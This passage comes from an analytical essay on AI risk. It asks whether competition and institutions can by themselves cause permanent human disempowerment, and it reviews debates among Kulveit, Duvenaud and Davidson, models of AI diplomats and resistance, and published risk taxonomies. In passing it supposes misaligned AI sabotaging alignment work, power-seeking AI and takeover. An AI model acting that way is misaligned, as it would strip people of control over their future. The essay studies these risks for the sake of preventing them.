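Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI must be accurate where people can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Companies could also use truthful models internally even if they sold flattering ones. Nearly everyone with power would have to refuse advice in their own interest for the story to end in disempowerment.

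### Is handing over control a loss?

Davidson also questions the assumption that people should keep making decisions. He thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI that could do better, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If a city let AI run its hospitals, its residents might get more of what they wanted, and they would then have gained influence over their health.

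This works well for hospitals, but less well for governments. Kulveit asked whom government AI would be aligned with. If it served the state, politicians might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and he expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight this. Davidson's own answer is to give everyone an AI that represents their political interests.

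In a comment on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Matthew Barnett asked whether gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical point of view. He pointed out that most people do not regret the aristocracy's loss of influence through the industrial revolution. Duvenaud responded to a similar suggestion, that people should widen their moral concern to include AI, by saying that any takeover becomes desirable if we change our values to favour the winner. He thinks the more important question is whether AI systems in control would care about us.

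If Davidson is right, people who delegate to faithful AI may still be in control, so the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear has not happened. Barnett instead argues that the loss could happen without being a catastrophe. Neither argument shows that a society would be safe if it delegated to AI serving only companies and governments and then found that it could not reverse the decision.

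### Dealing with problems as they appear

Davidson thinks people could respond to gradual disempowerment as it happens. A power-seeking AI or a group planning a coup might be unstoppable by the time anyone noticed, so preparing for these dangers is urgent. A slower process would give people time to understand it, and they would have much better AI to help them. If it threatened everyone, they would all have a strong reason to stop it.

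This argument is persuasive for problems that leave people's power intact while they learn, but less so for gradual disempowerment, in which they lose that power. In the earlier example with 30 per cent growth, automated firms' share of output rose from 9 per cent in the tenth year to 52 per cent in the twentieth. Citizens who waited for convincing evidence might not get it until their strikes and taxes mattered much less.

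Davidson adds that the scenario may need a level of alignment that would not last. He thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but not seeking power. But companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. Systems that were helpful enough would improve alignment further and shrink the problem, while if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He allows that AI could stay between these two cases, perhaps because people never chose to make it truthful.

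### What "10X less likely" covers

Davidson accepts that there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even after researchers solve technical alignment. He guesses that these are "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

The guess covers only cases in which nobody keeps control. It excludes a gradual process that disempowers most people and leaves a few in charge, which he finds much more convincing, and a slow loss of control to AI that is misaligned but not power-seeking. He gives no calculation and does not make clear whether he means ten times less likely than each of the two alternatives or than both together.

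Davidson's guess is a reason to give other dangers priority, but it does not support the claim that structure is only a risk factor. If the two alternatives together had a probability of 20 per cent (an invented figure), and the guess applied to both together, the probability of everyone being disempowered even with aligned AI would be 2 per cent. That is the same as the structural part in case B in the earlier example, where structure counted as a source.

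Davidson had asked in his summary whether the scenario was as plausible as AI takeovers and coups. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that it only needed to be plausible enough to be worth considering. Davidson agreed that this was fair and qualified his summary.

### A personal AI for everyone

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and others have argued that AI aligned with particular people or organisations would naturally work against disempowerment on their behalf. If each person had a faithful AI representative, it could warn its owner that a new law would weaken her vote and help her oppose it.

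Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that giving each person an AI representative would help but would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments would have AI too, and could usually pay for more computing power. Someone suing a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but they are still human, and she may find a lawyer who is just as clever. If both sides relied on AI instead, she might have a cheap model while the company used the most powerful one available.

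Kulveit starts with illustrative figures in which people have 60 per cent of the world's ability to pursue goals, and companies and states have 20 per cent each. If AI makes people twice as effective but makes companies and states six times as effective, people's share falls to 33 per cent (120 out of 360), even though each person can do twice as much as before.

The sixfold gain is invented, and institutions might not benefit so much more than individuals. But Kulveit gives a reason to expect institutions to gain more. A company now loses information and time as decisions pass between employees, whereas its AI systems could share information and act together. Millions of personal representatives would still have to reconcile the different wishes of the people they served. He concludes that people also need a state that protects and strengthens their influence.

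Duvenaud compares the situation to monkeys in a forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who argue sincerely for their interests. But the city's businesses and government keep offering more money for the land, until even monkeys with investments have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. He argues that good representation may not help those who can no longer take part in creating wealth.

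When another commenter compared people to monkeys, Davidson noted that the human economy does not exist to provide monkeys with goods, whereas an AI economy would begin by serving people. People would also start out owning property and writing the laws, which the monkeys in the city never did. The analogy therefore describes where people might end up better than how they would get there.

### AI diplomats in an arms race

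Duvenaud gives the example of a group of small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat that represents it faithfully, and asks whether the diplomats could stop the race.

In a hypothetical example, two states each choose whether to arm, which here means handing more military and economic decisions to AI. If both hold back, each gains 3 points a year, and if both arm, each gains 1. If only one arms, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In a single year, each state does better by arming whatever the other does, so both arm and gain 1 point each, although they could have gained 3 each by holding back.

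The states will probably meet again, though, and Davidson thinks this makes cooperation much easier. Suppose the diplomats agree that both states will hold back, and that if either is caught arming, both will arm from then on. Let *p* be the chance that the rivalry continues for another year, and let *k* be the number of years for which a state can arm in secret. Then

value of keeping the treaty = 3 / (1 − *p*)

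value of cheating = (5 − 4*p*ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)

Keeping the treaty is at least as good as cheating if *p*ᵏ is at least one half. When *p* is 0.9, the treaty holds if each state can detect cheating within six years, but when *p* is 0.8, it holds only if detection takes no more than three years.

AI could help by spotting secret weapons programmes sooner, but it might also make them easier to hide. Davidson, arguing against his own view, says that a diplomat might have to inspect another country's AI, including its code and training data, before trusting it. The other country would refuse, fearing that the diplomat would pass on its secrets. The diplomats might therefore need to trust each other before they could gather the evidence to justify that trust.

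A state that could win permanently by cheating would be even harder to restrain. It would gain 5 every year instead of 3, and catching it later would make no difference.

Clever diplomats could also fail to agree on how to share the benefits. Suppose the two states can make payments to each other to divide the extra 4 a year that peace brings them in total. Each diplomat may try to commit publicly to accepting no less than 70 per cent, hoping the other will settle for the rest. If both do so at the same time, their demands add up to 5.6 out of the 4 available, and the treaty fails. Duvenaud worries about such contests, and about less capable diplomats rejecting a complicated compromise because they suspect it will eventually disempower their side.

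All the diplomats in this example do what their states want. If the race led each state to hand over so much control that its people could never regain it, the cause would be structural. If the race ended in nuclear war, the catastrophe would involve an established source.

Duvenaud is not certain that the diplomats would fail. He thinks the main questions are whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together, and how much people would have to give up to avoid a race. There is little evidence either way. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AI systems of different abilities bargain with each other, but he wrote in 2025 that the group had cut this work almost to nothing for lack of money. An experiment could give negotiators more capable models, vary how easily they can cheat, and record how often they reach and keep an agreement.

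### Power in the hands of a few

Even if everyone with a large company or an army kept control of their own AI, most people could still lose their influence. Davidson thinks this is the more likely result. AI would do the work, profits would go to a few owners, and governments would have less reason to listen to everybody else.

Whether this counts as misuse depends on how it happens. A general who uses AI weapons to seize the government is misusing AI. But Davidson notes that a small group could also gain power without seeking it, through markets and competition. A family that owns shares in an AI company might reinvest the dividends and after thirty years own a large part of the economy, without any of them having wanted to disempower anybody.

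Most real cases would probably lie between the general and the family. For example, the owners might lawfully fund politicians who opposed taxes on AI profits, knowing this would weaken other people's influence. Duvenaud asks whether starting a company or a political party is a power grab, and observes that the more slowly events move, the harder it is to distinguish seizing power from trying not to fall behind. A reasonable test is whether the owners used AI to take influence away from others. If they mainly wanted to protect their income, the loss of influence was a known side effect, and the definition of misuse does not cover it.

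Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment is mostly a useful way of looking at misalignment and concentrated power. But because concentrated power can result from structure, his argument does not show that structure is only a risk factor. His tenfold comparison combines coups with unintended concentration of power, and only the coups are clearly misuse.

As with the monopolies that Bales describes, it is uncertain whether permanent concentration would be an existential catastrophe. If a few hundred people controlled the future, they might choose a good one and share their wealth, but everyone else would depend on their generosity.

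### Resistance

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios underestimate people. His objection does not depend on AI being aligned. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes many ways in which one harm strengthens another but no feedback that would slow the process. In a real society, lost jobs might lead to protests, protests to new laws, and new laws to less automation.

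Jedlička expects people who depend on the AI industry for their living to defend it, and people who have lost jobs or independence to organise against it. Workers have resisted new technology many times. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the people who organise against AI would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

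Resistance could begin well before AI could replace most people. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough. Just as customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, voters who expect AI to make them powerless might elect a government that stops AI development.

He also criticises the assumption that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party has tight control over the economy and public debate. AI might therefore spread at different speeds in different regions and lead to different results. Gradual disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe only if it happened everywhere despite these differences, perhaps because cautious regions fell so far behind that they lost their independence.

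The objection that these scenarios contain no restraining feedback is slightly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens when citizens turn to the government for help, and argue that this remedy may fail. Jedlička acknowledges that they also briefly mention revolt and expect AI-assisted security forces to contain it. His examples are better evidence that people resist disruptive technology than that resistance works. He notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

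Screenwriters could put pressure on studios because studios needed scripts. That kind of pressure weakens as AI takes over. In a very simple model, let *a* be the share of work that AI does, and suppose that people's anger grows in proportion to *a* while their power to disrupt the economy shrinks in proportion to 1 − *a*. The strength of resistance is then

*a* × (1 − *a*)

Resistance is 0.09 when AI does a tenth of the work, rises to 0.25 when it does half, and falls back to 0.09 when it does nine tenths. If changing the law takes resistance of at least 0.2, people can succeed only while AI does between about 28 and 72 per cent of the work. If we treat AI's share of output in the earlier growth example as its share of work, this period lasts about eight years when automated firms grow by 30 per cent a year and about 29 years when they grow by 10 per cent.

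The model leaves out voting, which does not require a job, and the possibility that people foresee the problem and act early. Both factors support Jedlička's position. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI companies would buy off their opponents with cheap goods and generous benefits, which supports the position of Kulveit and colleagues.

Public resistance also poses a problem for the view that structure is itself a source of catastrophe. If people revolted and a government crushed them with AI weapons, that would be misuse, so the catastrophe would not be purely structural. For it to be purely structural, resistance would have to fail in some other way. People might be too comfortable to protest, or divided over what to demand, or they might win strict laws at home only for their country to lose out to rivals without such laws.

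A convincing reply to Jedlička would describe who is likely to resist at each stage, what power they still have, and why that power is not enough. Places that have already restricted AI after public pressure could provide evidence. If their rules last and their economies stay competitive, resistance is a serious obstacle to gradual disempowerment. If governments keep repealing the rules because companies move elsewhere, the argument that competition defeats resistance becomes much stronger.

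## How risk taxonomies classify structure, and what follows

Researchers classify competition and institutions differently in their lists of AI risks, mostly because they made the lists for different purposes. Some give competition and institutions an entry beside misuse and misalignment, some treat them as background conditions, and several do both. None of these researchers set out to test whether structure can cause a catastrophe by itself, so finding "AI race" on a list of sources is weak evidence that it can.

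### Competition as a separate entry

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs (systems that humans can no longer control). It pairs each source with a different type of "proximate" cause, and classes the AI race as "environmental/structural".

A proximate cause is normally the one closest to the harm, but in their own examples the race is often much further back. In one, the race leads to harm through misuse when a competing company saves money on information security, one of its systems leaks, and a malicious person obtains it. In another, it leads to harm through misalignment when hurried researchers mistake a general improvement in capabilities for progress on safety, and people later lose control of a powerful system.

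Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a more direct route, in which military or commercial competition rushes people into giving AI systems decision-making power until humanity is disempowered. Their entry for the race therefore treats structure as both a risk factor and a possible source. They list it separately because they think work on existential risk has concentrated too much on targeted measures, such as technical research on controlling AI, and they want broader ones too, including safety regulation and international coordination.

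In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki also treat competitive deployment and organisational failure as separate pathways, alongside misalignment and harmful use. They separate the pathways because each may need different safeguards. Better containment might stop a misaligned system, for example, but it would not help a government that cannot agree with its rivals on a common rule.

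However, the Sienickis trace the competitive pathway partly to unsafe deployment, so some catastrophes on that pathway would also be accidents. The pathway they outline to permanent disempowerment, which begins when people hand important decisions to AI, is a better candidate for a purely structural one. They stress that each step needs its own evidence.

### Harm that changing one actor would not prevent

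*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from AI as capable as highly skilled people. It divides these risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Its authors include Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the structural perspective in 2019, and Rohin Shah, who had worried that the word "structural" excuses people.

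This definition is stricter than the 2019 criterion in one respect. In the earlier example, five companies in a race skip the same test. The risk is structural under the 2019 criterion, but repairing the one model that caused a disaster would have prevented it, so Shah and colleagues could classify that disaster as a mistake.

Even so, their definition doesn't guarantee that a structural harm has no direct source. If a hundred companies used misaligned systems, and any fifty of those systems could together ruin the economy, correcting one system would not prevent the harm. The harm would therefore count as structural, even though correcting all the systems would prevent it.

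Shah and colleagues group risks by what a developer can do about them. A developer can restrict access to prevent misuse, and can train and monitor its models to prevent harm from misalignment. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create by itself, so the paper leaves them out. This exclusion reflects a judgement about an AI company's job and does not imply that the risks are small. They also warn that competitive pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety, so they recognise structure as a risk factor too.

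The International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts wrote to inform governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks include effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The report discusses the pressure to put speed before safety separately, as an obstacle to managing risk. It therefore counts a possible result of structural change as a risk, but not one of the main causes of that change.

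### Structure as a background condition

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, a paper that Kilian last revised in May 2025, concentrates on what happens before the final harm. His framework has three categories:

- **Antecedent structural causes** are social conditions that shape how people use AI. Software developers have a strong tradition of publishing their work, for example, which could spread a dangerous model before anyone understands it.
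- **Antecedent AI system causes** start with the technology. Kilian's example is recommendation algorithms that may make people's political views more extreme.
- **Deleterious feedback loops** occur when causes strengthen one another. Companies race to release products, governments invest more because they fear foreign rivals, and the investment intensifies the companies' race.

Kilian describes structural risks as distinct from direct threats but also "foundational to their character and severity". This mostly makes structure a risk factor, and he agrees with *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structural risk is easier to understand as a perspective. But he also worries that organisations will gradually give up control as they hand decisions to AI for efficiency, which could happen without an attack or a fault. His framework suits his aim of helping national security officials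 find early points to intervene.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish failures between AI systems from the factors that make those failures likely. They identify three failure modes. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among systems with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among systems with different goals. Collusion occurs when systems cooperate even though people want them to compete, as when pricing systems keep prices high together.

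"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" lists seven risk factors, including selection pressures. For instance, if customers always choose the AI negotiator that bargains hardest, developers will produce more aggressive negotiators, and deals that would have helped both sides may collapse. Listing risk factors separately from types of failure makes sense because one factor can contribute to several types. Private information, for example, can cause miscoordination between allies or conflict between rivals.

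Selection pressures are only a risk factor in this scheme, but some of the failures could themselves be structural. For example, Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents can conflict even if each is aligned with the person or organisation it serves, because those people or organisations may have opposing interests.

Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and how many agents are involved, instead of assigning it to a single category. Gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves many agents and develops through feedback rather than linearly. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) make the sharpest division, counting systemic risks as a cause of harm and race dynamics as something that amplifies other causes.

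Most of these authors don't use "source" and "factor" exactly as defined earlier, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Classification | What it calls structural, or the nearest equivalent | Source or factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | Both |
| Shah and colleagues | Harm that changing one person or system would not prevent | Both, but mainly a source |
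| Grey and Segerie | Systemic risks and, separately, race dynamics | Systemic risks are a source and race dynamics a factor |
| Hammond and colleagues | Selection pressures and other conditions behind failures between AI systems | Factor, though some of the failures could be structural |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Systemic risks, including loss of autonomy | Source, with competitive pressure as an obstacle to managing risk |
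| Kilian | Social causes, AI system causes and feedback loops | Mostly a factor |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Competitive deployment and organisational failure | Source |
| Chin | Risks that develop through feedback and interaction | Either, depending on the pathway |

### Systemic risks and amplifiers

Grey and Segerie, in a chapter of an AI safety textbook, sort risks by what bears primary responsibility for the harm, to show where people could intervene. In misuse, that is a person, and in misalignment, it is an AI system. Systemic risks emerge from how AI interacts with society, and responsibility for them is spread across many actors.

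Most of Grey and Segerie's discussion of systemic risks concerns harms that build up slowly, including concentration of power, mass unemployment and "enfeeblement", in which people who rely on AI lose the skills and confidence to manage without it. They write that systemic risks can arise even when every AI system works as designed. They compare these risks to the 2008 financial crisis, which they attribute to many institutions making choices that were reasonable individually but dangerous in combination.

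Their amplifiers are race dynamics, accidents, corporate indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability. A race amplifies misuse and misalignment, mainly by leaving less time for precautions. It also amplifies systemic risks, because companies and governments build AI into important services before society can adapt. Their example is algorithmic trading, which spread quickly because speed was profitable, before markets had adequate mechanisms to halt a crash.

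Grey and Segerie's division has a clear advantage over a list that puts the race beside misuse and misalignment, because it shows that competition affects all the other risks. A reader of such a list might think competition was a separate problem for diplomats and economists to solve.

The division is harder to maintain in their own account of disempowerment. They adapt Critch's story of the production web and describe an automated steel manufacturer that asks hundreds of suppliers for prices. Automated suppliers answer within seconds and the others take hours, so within months the manufacturer buys only from automated suppliers. The chief executive of another company insists that people approve important decisions. Her competitors close deals in minutes while her company takes hours, and her shareholders revolt.

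Competition does more in this story than speed up a change that was already happening. The manufacturer abandons human-run suppliers because waiting for them costs money, and the chief executive cannot keep people in charge because her rivals don't. If race dynamics are only an amplifier, there must be some risk for them to amplify:

risk with competition = risk without competition × amplification

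If the risk of permanent disempowerment were 2 per cent without competition and 6 per cent with it, "amplifier" would be a good description of competition. But if the risk without competition were zero, multiplying it would still give zero, so competition would be one of the causes of any risk that appeared once companies began to compete.

Grey and Segerie's discussion of enfeeblement gives some reason to think that the risk would not disappear without commercial or military rivalry, because people also delegate for convenience. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation may lose some of their sense of direction, although no competitor forces them to use it. A society could become dependent on AI in the same way.

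Without competition, a society might find it easier to reverse its dependence on AI. Drivers can learn to read maps again, and a company that regrets replacing its managers can hire new ones if it can survive a few slow and expensive years. Competition may remove that option. If so, it both speeds up delegation and helps make the loss of control permanent, and that permanence would make the loss an existential catastrophe.

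Grey and Segerie accept that their categories overlap. Some of the systemic risks involve misuse, such as governments using AI surveillance to control their citizens. They list accidents as an amplifier, but also write that accidents can have catastrophic outcomes themselves. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit neatly into any one category.

The distinction between source and amplifier works better when applied to the role a cause plays in a particular pathway. A race is an amplifier when it leads a company to neglect security and a thief steals its model. It is part of the source when it leads companies with reliable systems to remove people from every important decision. The first is a mediated effect of structure, and the second is a direct effect.

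Ord counts war between great powers as a risk factor but includes a slow slide into AI control among the threats from AI. This is consistent, since war makes several catastrophes more likely, while a permanent loss of control is itself a catastrophe. But rivalry between great powers could contribute to both, by starting a war or by pushing each country to hand more of its government to AI. An author can therefore list structure as a risk factor or as a threat, depending on whether they name the condition or its result.

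### How experts divide the probability

Surveys might show how much of the risk experts consider structural, but the available ones ask slightly different questions. In 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge how likely it was that each of various scenarios had been the cause. The options included a takeover by a superintelligent system, the two scenarios in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war and misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably, and no scenario was a clear favourite.

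The result is mainly of historical interest, because the survey came before ChatGPT and the argument published by Kulveit and colleagues. The survey also had no separate option for a permanent loss of human control without war, misuse or misaligned systems. The closest option was Christiano's account of systems that pursue measurable goals, but he presents it as a failure of alignment. A respondent who considered this scenario likely might still have thought that structure was only a risk factor.

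*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more recent and draws on a Delphi survey of 272 experts. In a Delphi survey, experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how others responded. A risk's priority can differ from its probability, because an expert could give a fairly unlikely risk high priority if few people were working on it or if it would be impossible to reverse.

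Estimates of the total risk don't settle the question either. Grey and Segerie collect estimates ranging from zero (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 99.9 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Many have no time limit, and some include permanent disempowerment while others cover only extinction. Two experts who both estimate 10 per cent could also disagree about structure, if one expects only misaligned systems to cause a catastrophe and the other thinks half of the risk would remain if every system were aligned.

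A more useful survey would ask how likely people would be to lose control permanently even if nobody misused AI and every system worked as intended. It would also have to ask how likely a catastrophe without a direct source is in the actual world, since the two answers can differ.

### What the classification changes

If structure is only a risk factor, blocking every direct source is enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. That would be extremely difficult, but the goal would at least be clear. Developers would have to make their models safe and secure, and governments would have to ensure every developer did so.

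If structure is also a source of catastrophe, the total risk includes an additional, structural term. Catastrophe could then occur even if every model passes its safety tests. Suppose a regulator approves all the AI managers that a country's companies use because each one obeys its owner, resists hackers and refuses to help criminals. These tests do not show whether the companies could still operate without their AI managers, or whether voters could still change how the companies behave.

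Chin notes that leading AI companies typically assess model capabilities based on three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control. Gradual loss of control is harder to address during model development because it starts with general capabilities that people want. Chin therefore expects much of the work to happen later, when society decides how to use AI and how to support people who lose their jobs.

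The structural part would also make up more of the remaining risk as safety work succeeded. In case B of the earlier example, the risk with a direct source is 9 per cent and the structural risk is 2 per cent, so the structural part makes up 18 per cent of the total. If better safeguards removed nine tenths of the risk with a direct source, 0.9 percentage points of it would remain, and the structural part would make up 69 per cent of the new total. That share would be higher still if some of the worlds saved by those safeguards later failed for structural reasons. Someone who reasonably gives structure low priority today might therefore have to change that judgement as AI systems become safer.

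Responsibility would also change. Google DeepMind can reasonably concentrate on the risks its own researchers can reduce. But if every developer did the same, and regulators adopted the developers' lists, nobody would be responsible for measuring how dependent society was becoming on AI.

Hammond and colleagues suggest some tests that would cover part of this gap. Developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will increasingly interact. Researchers could put several in a simulated market and see whether they collude, or whether competition rewards harmful behaviour. This could reveal that pricing systems keep prices high even when each one passes its tests alone. It would reveal much less about whether a real government would still listen to its citizens once it no longer needed their taxes.

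Rules that work well against a risk factor may be inadequate against a source. Grey and Segerie argue that pharmaceutical companies compete fiercely but rarely neglect safety to win, because regulators demand extensive tests, injured patients can sue, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a good safety record. Similar rules for AI could stop companies from gaining an advantage by releasing dangerous models.

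These rules would not stop companies from gaining an advantage by replacing people with safe models. An AI manager that served its owner well would win approval, and nobody could sue over it unless it had injured someone. Preventing dependence would require different rules, such as a duty to keep enough trained staff to run essential services without AI.

A rule that gives every company more time to test its models helps whether structure is a source of catastrophe or a risk factor, so people who disagree on that question can support it. By reducing harmful pressure, the rule makes accidents, misalignment and misuse less likely. It may also slow the spread of delegation to AI, giving voters and governments more time to respond.

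Anyone who counts permanent concentration of power as a structural catastrophe should be more careful about merging AI companies to reduce competition. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a merger could make a race less reckless, but it would also leave fewer companies with more power. The merger might therefore reduce one part of structural risk and increase another.

The classification can also change which policy should come first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that compulsory testing would remove 3 percentage points of risk with a direct source and none of the structural part. Limits on the use of AI in government would remove 2 points of risk with a direct source, because fewer systems would be able to do great damage, and 1.5 points of the structural part. Someone who thinks there is no structural part should choose testing, which removes 3 points instead of 2, but someone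 who accepts the structural estimate should choose the limits, which remove 3.5 points in total.
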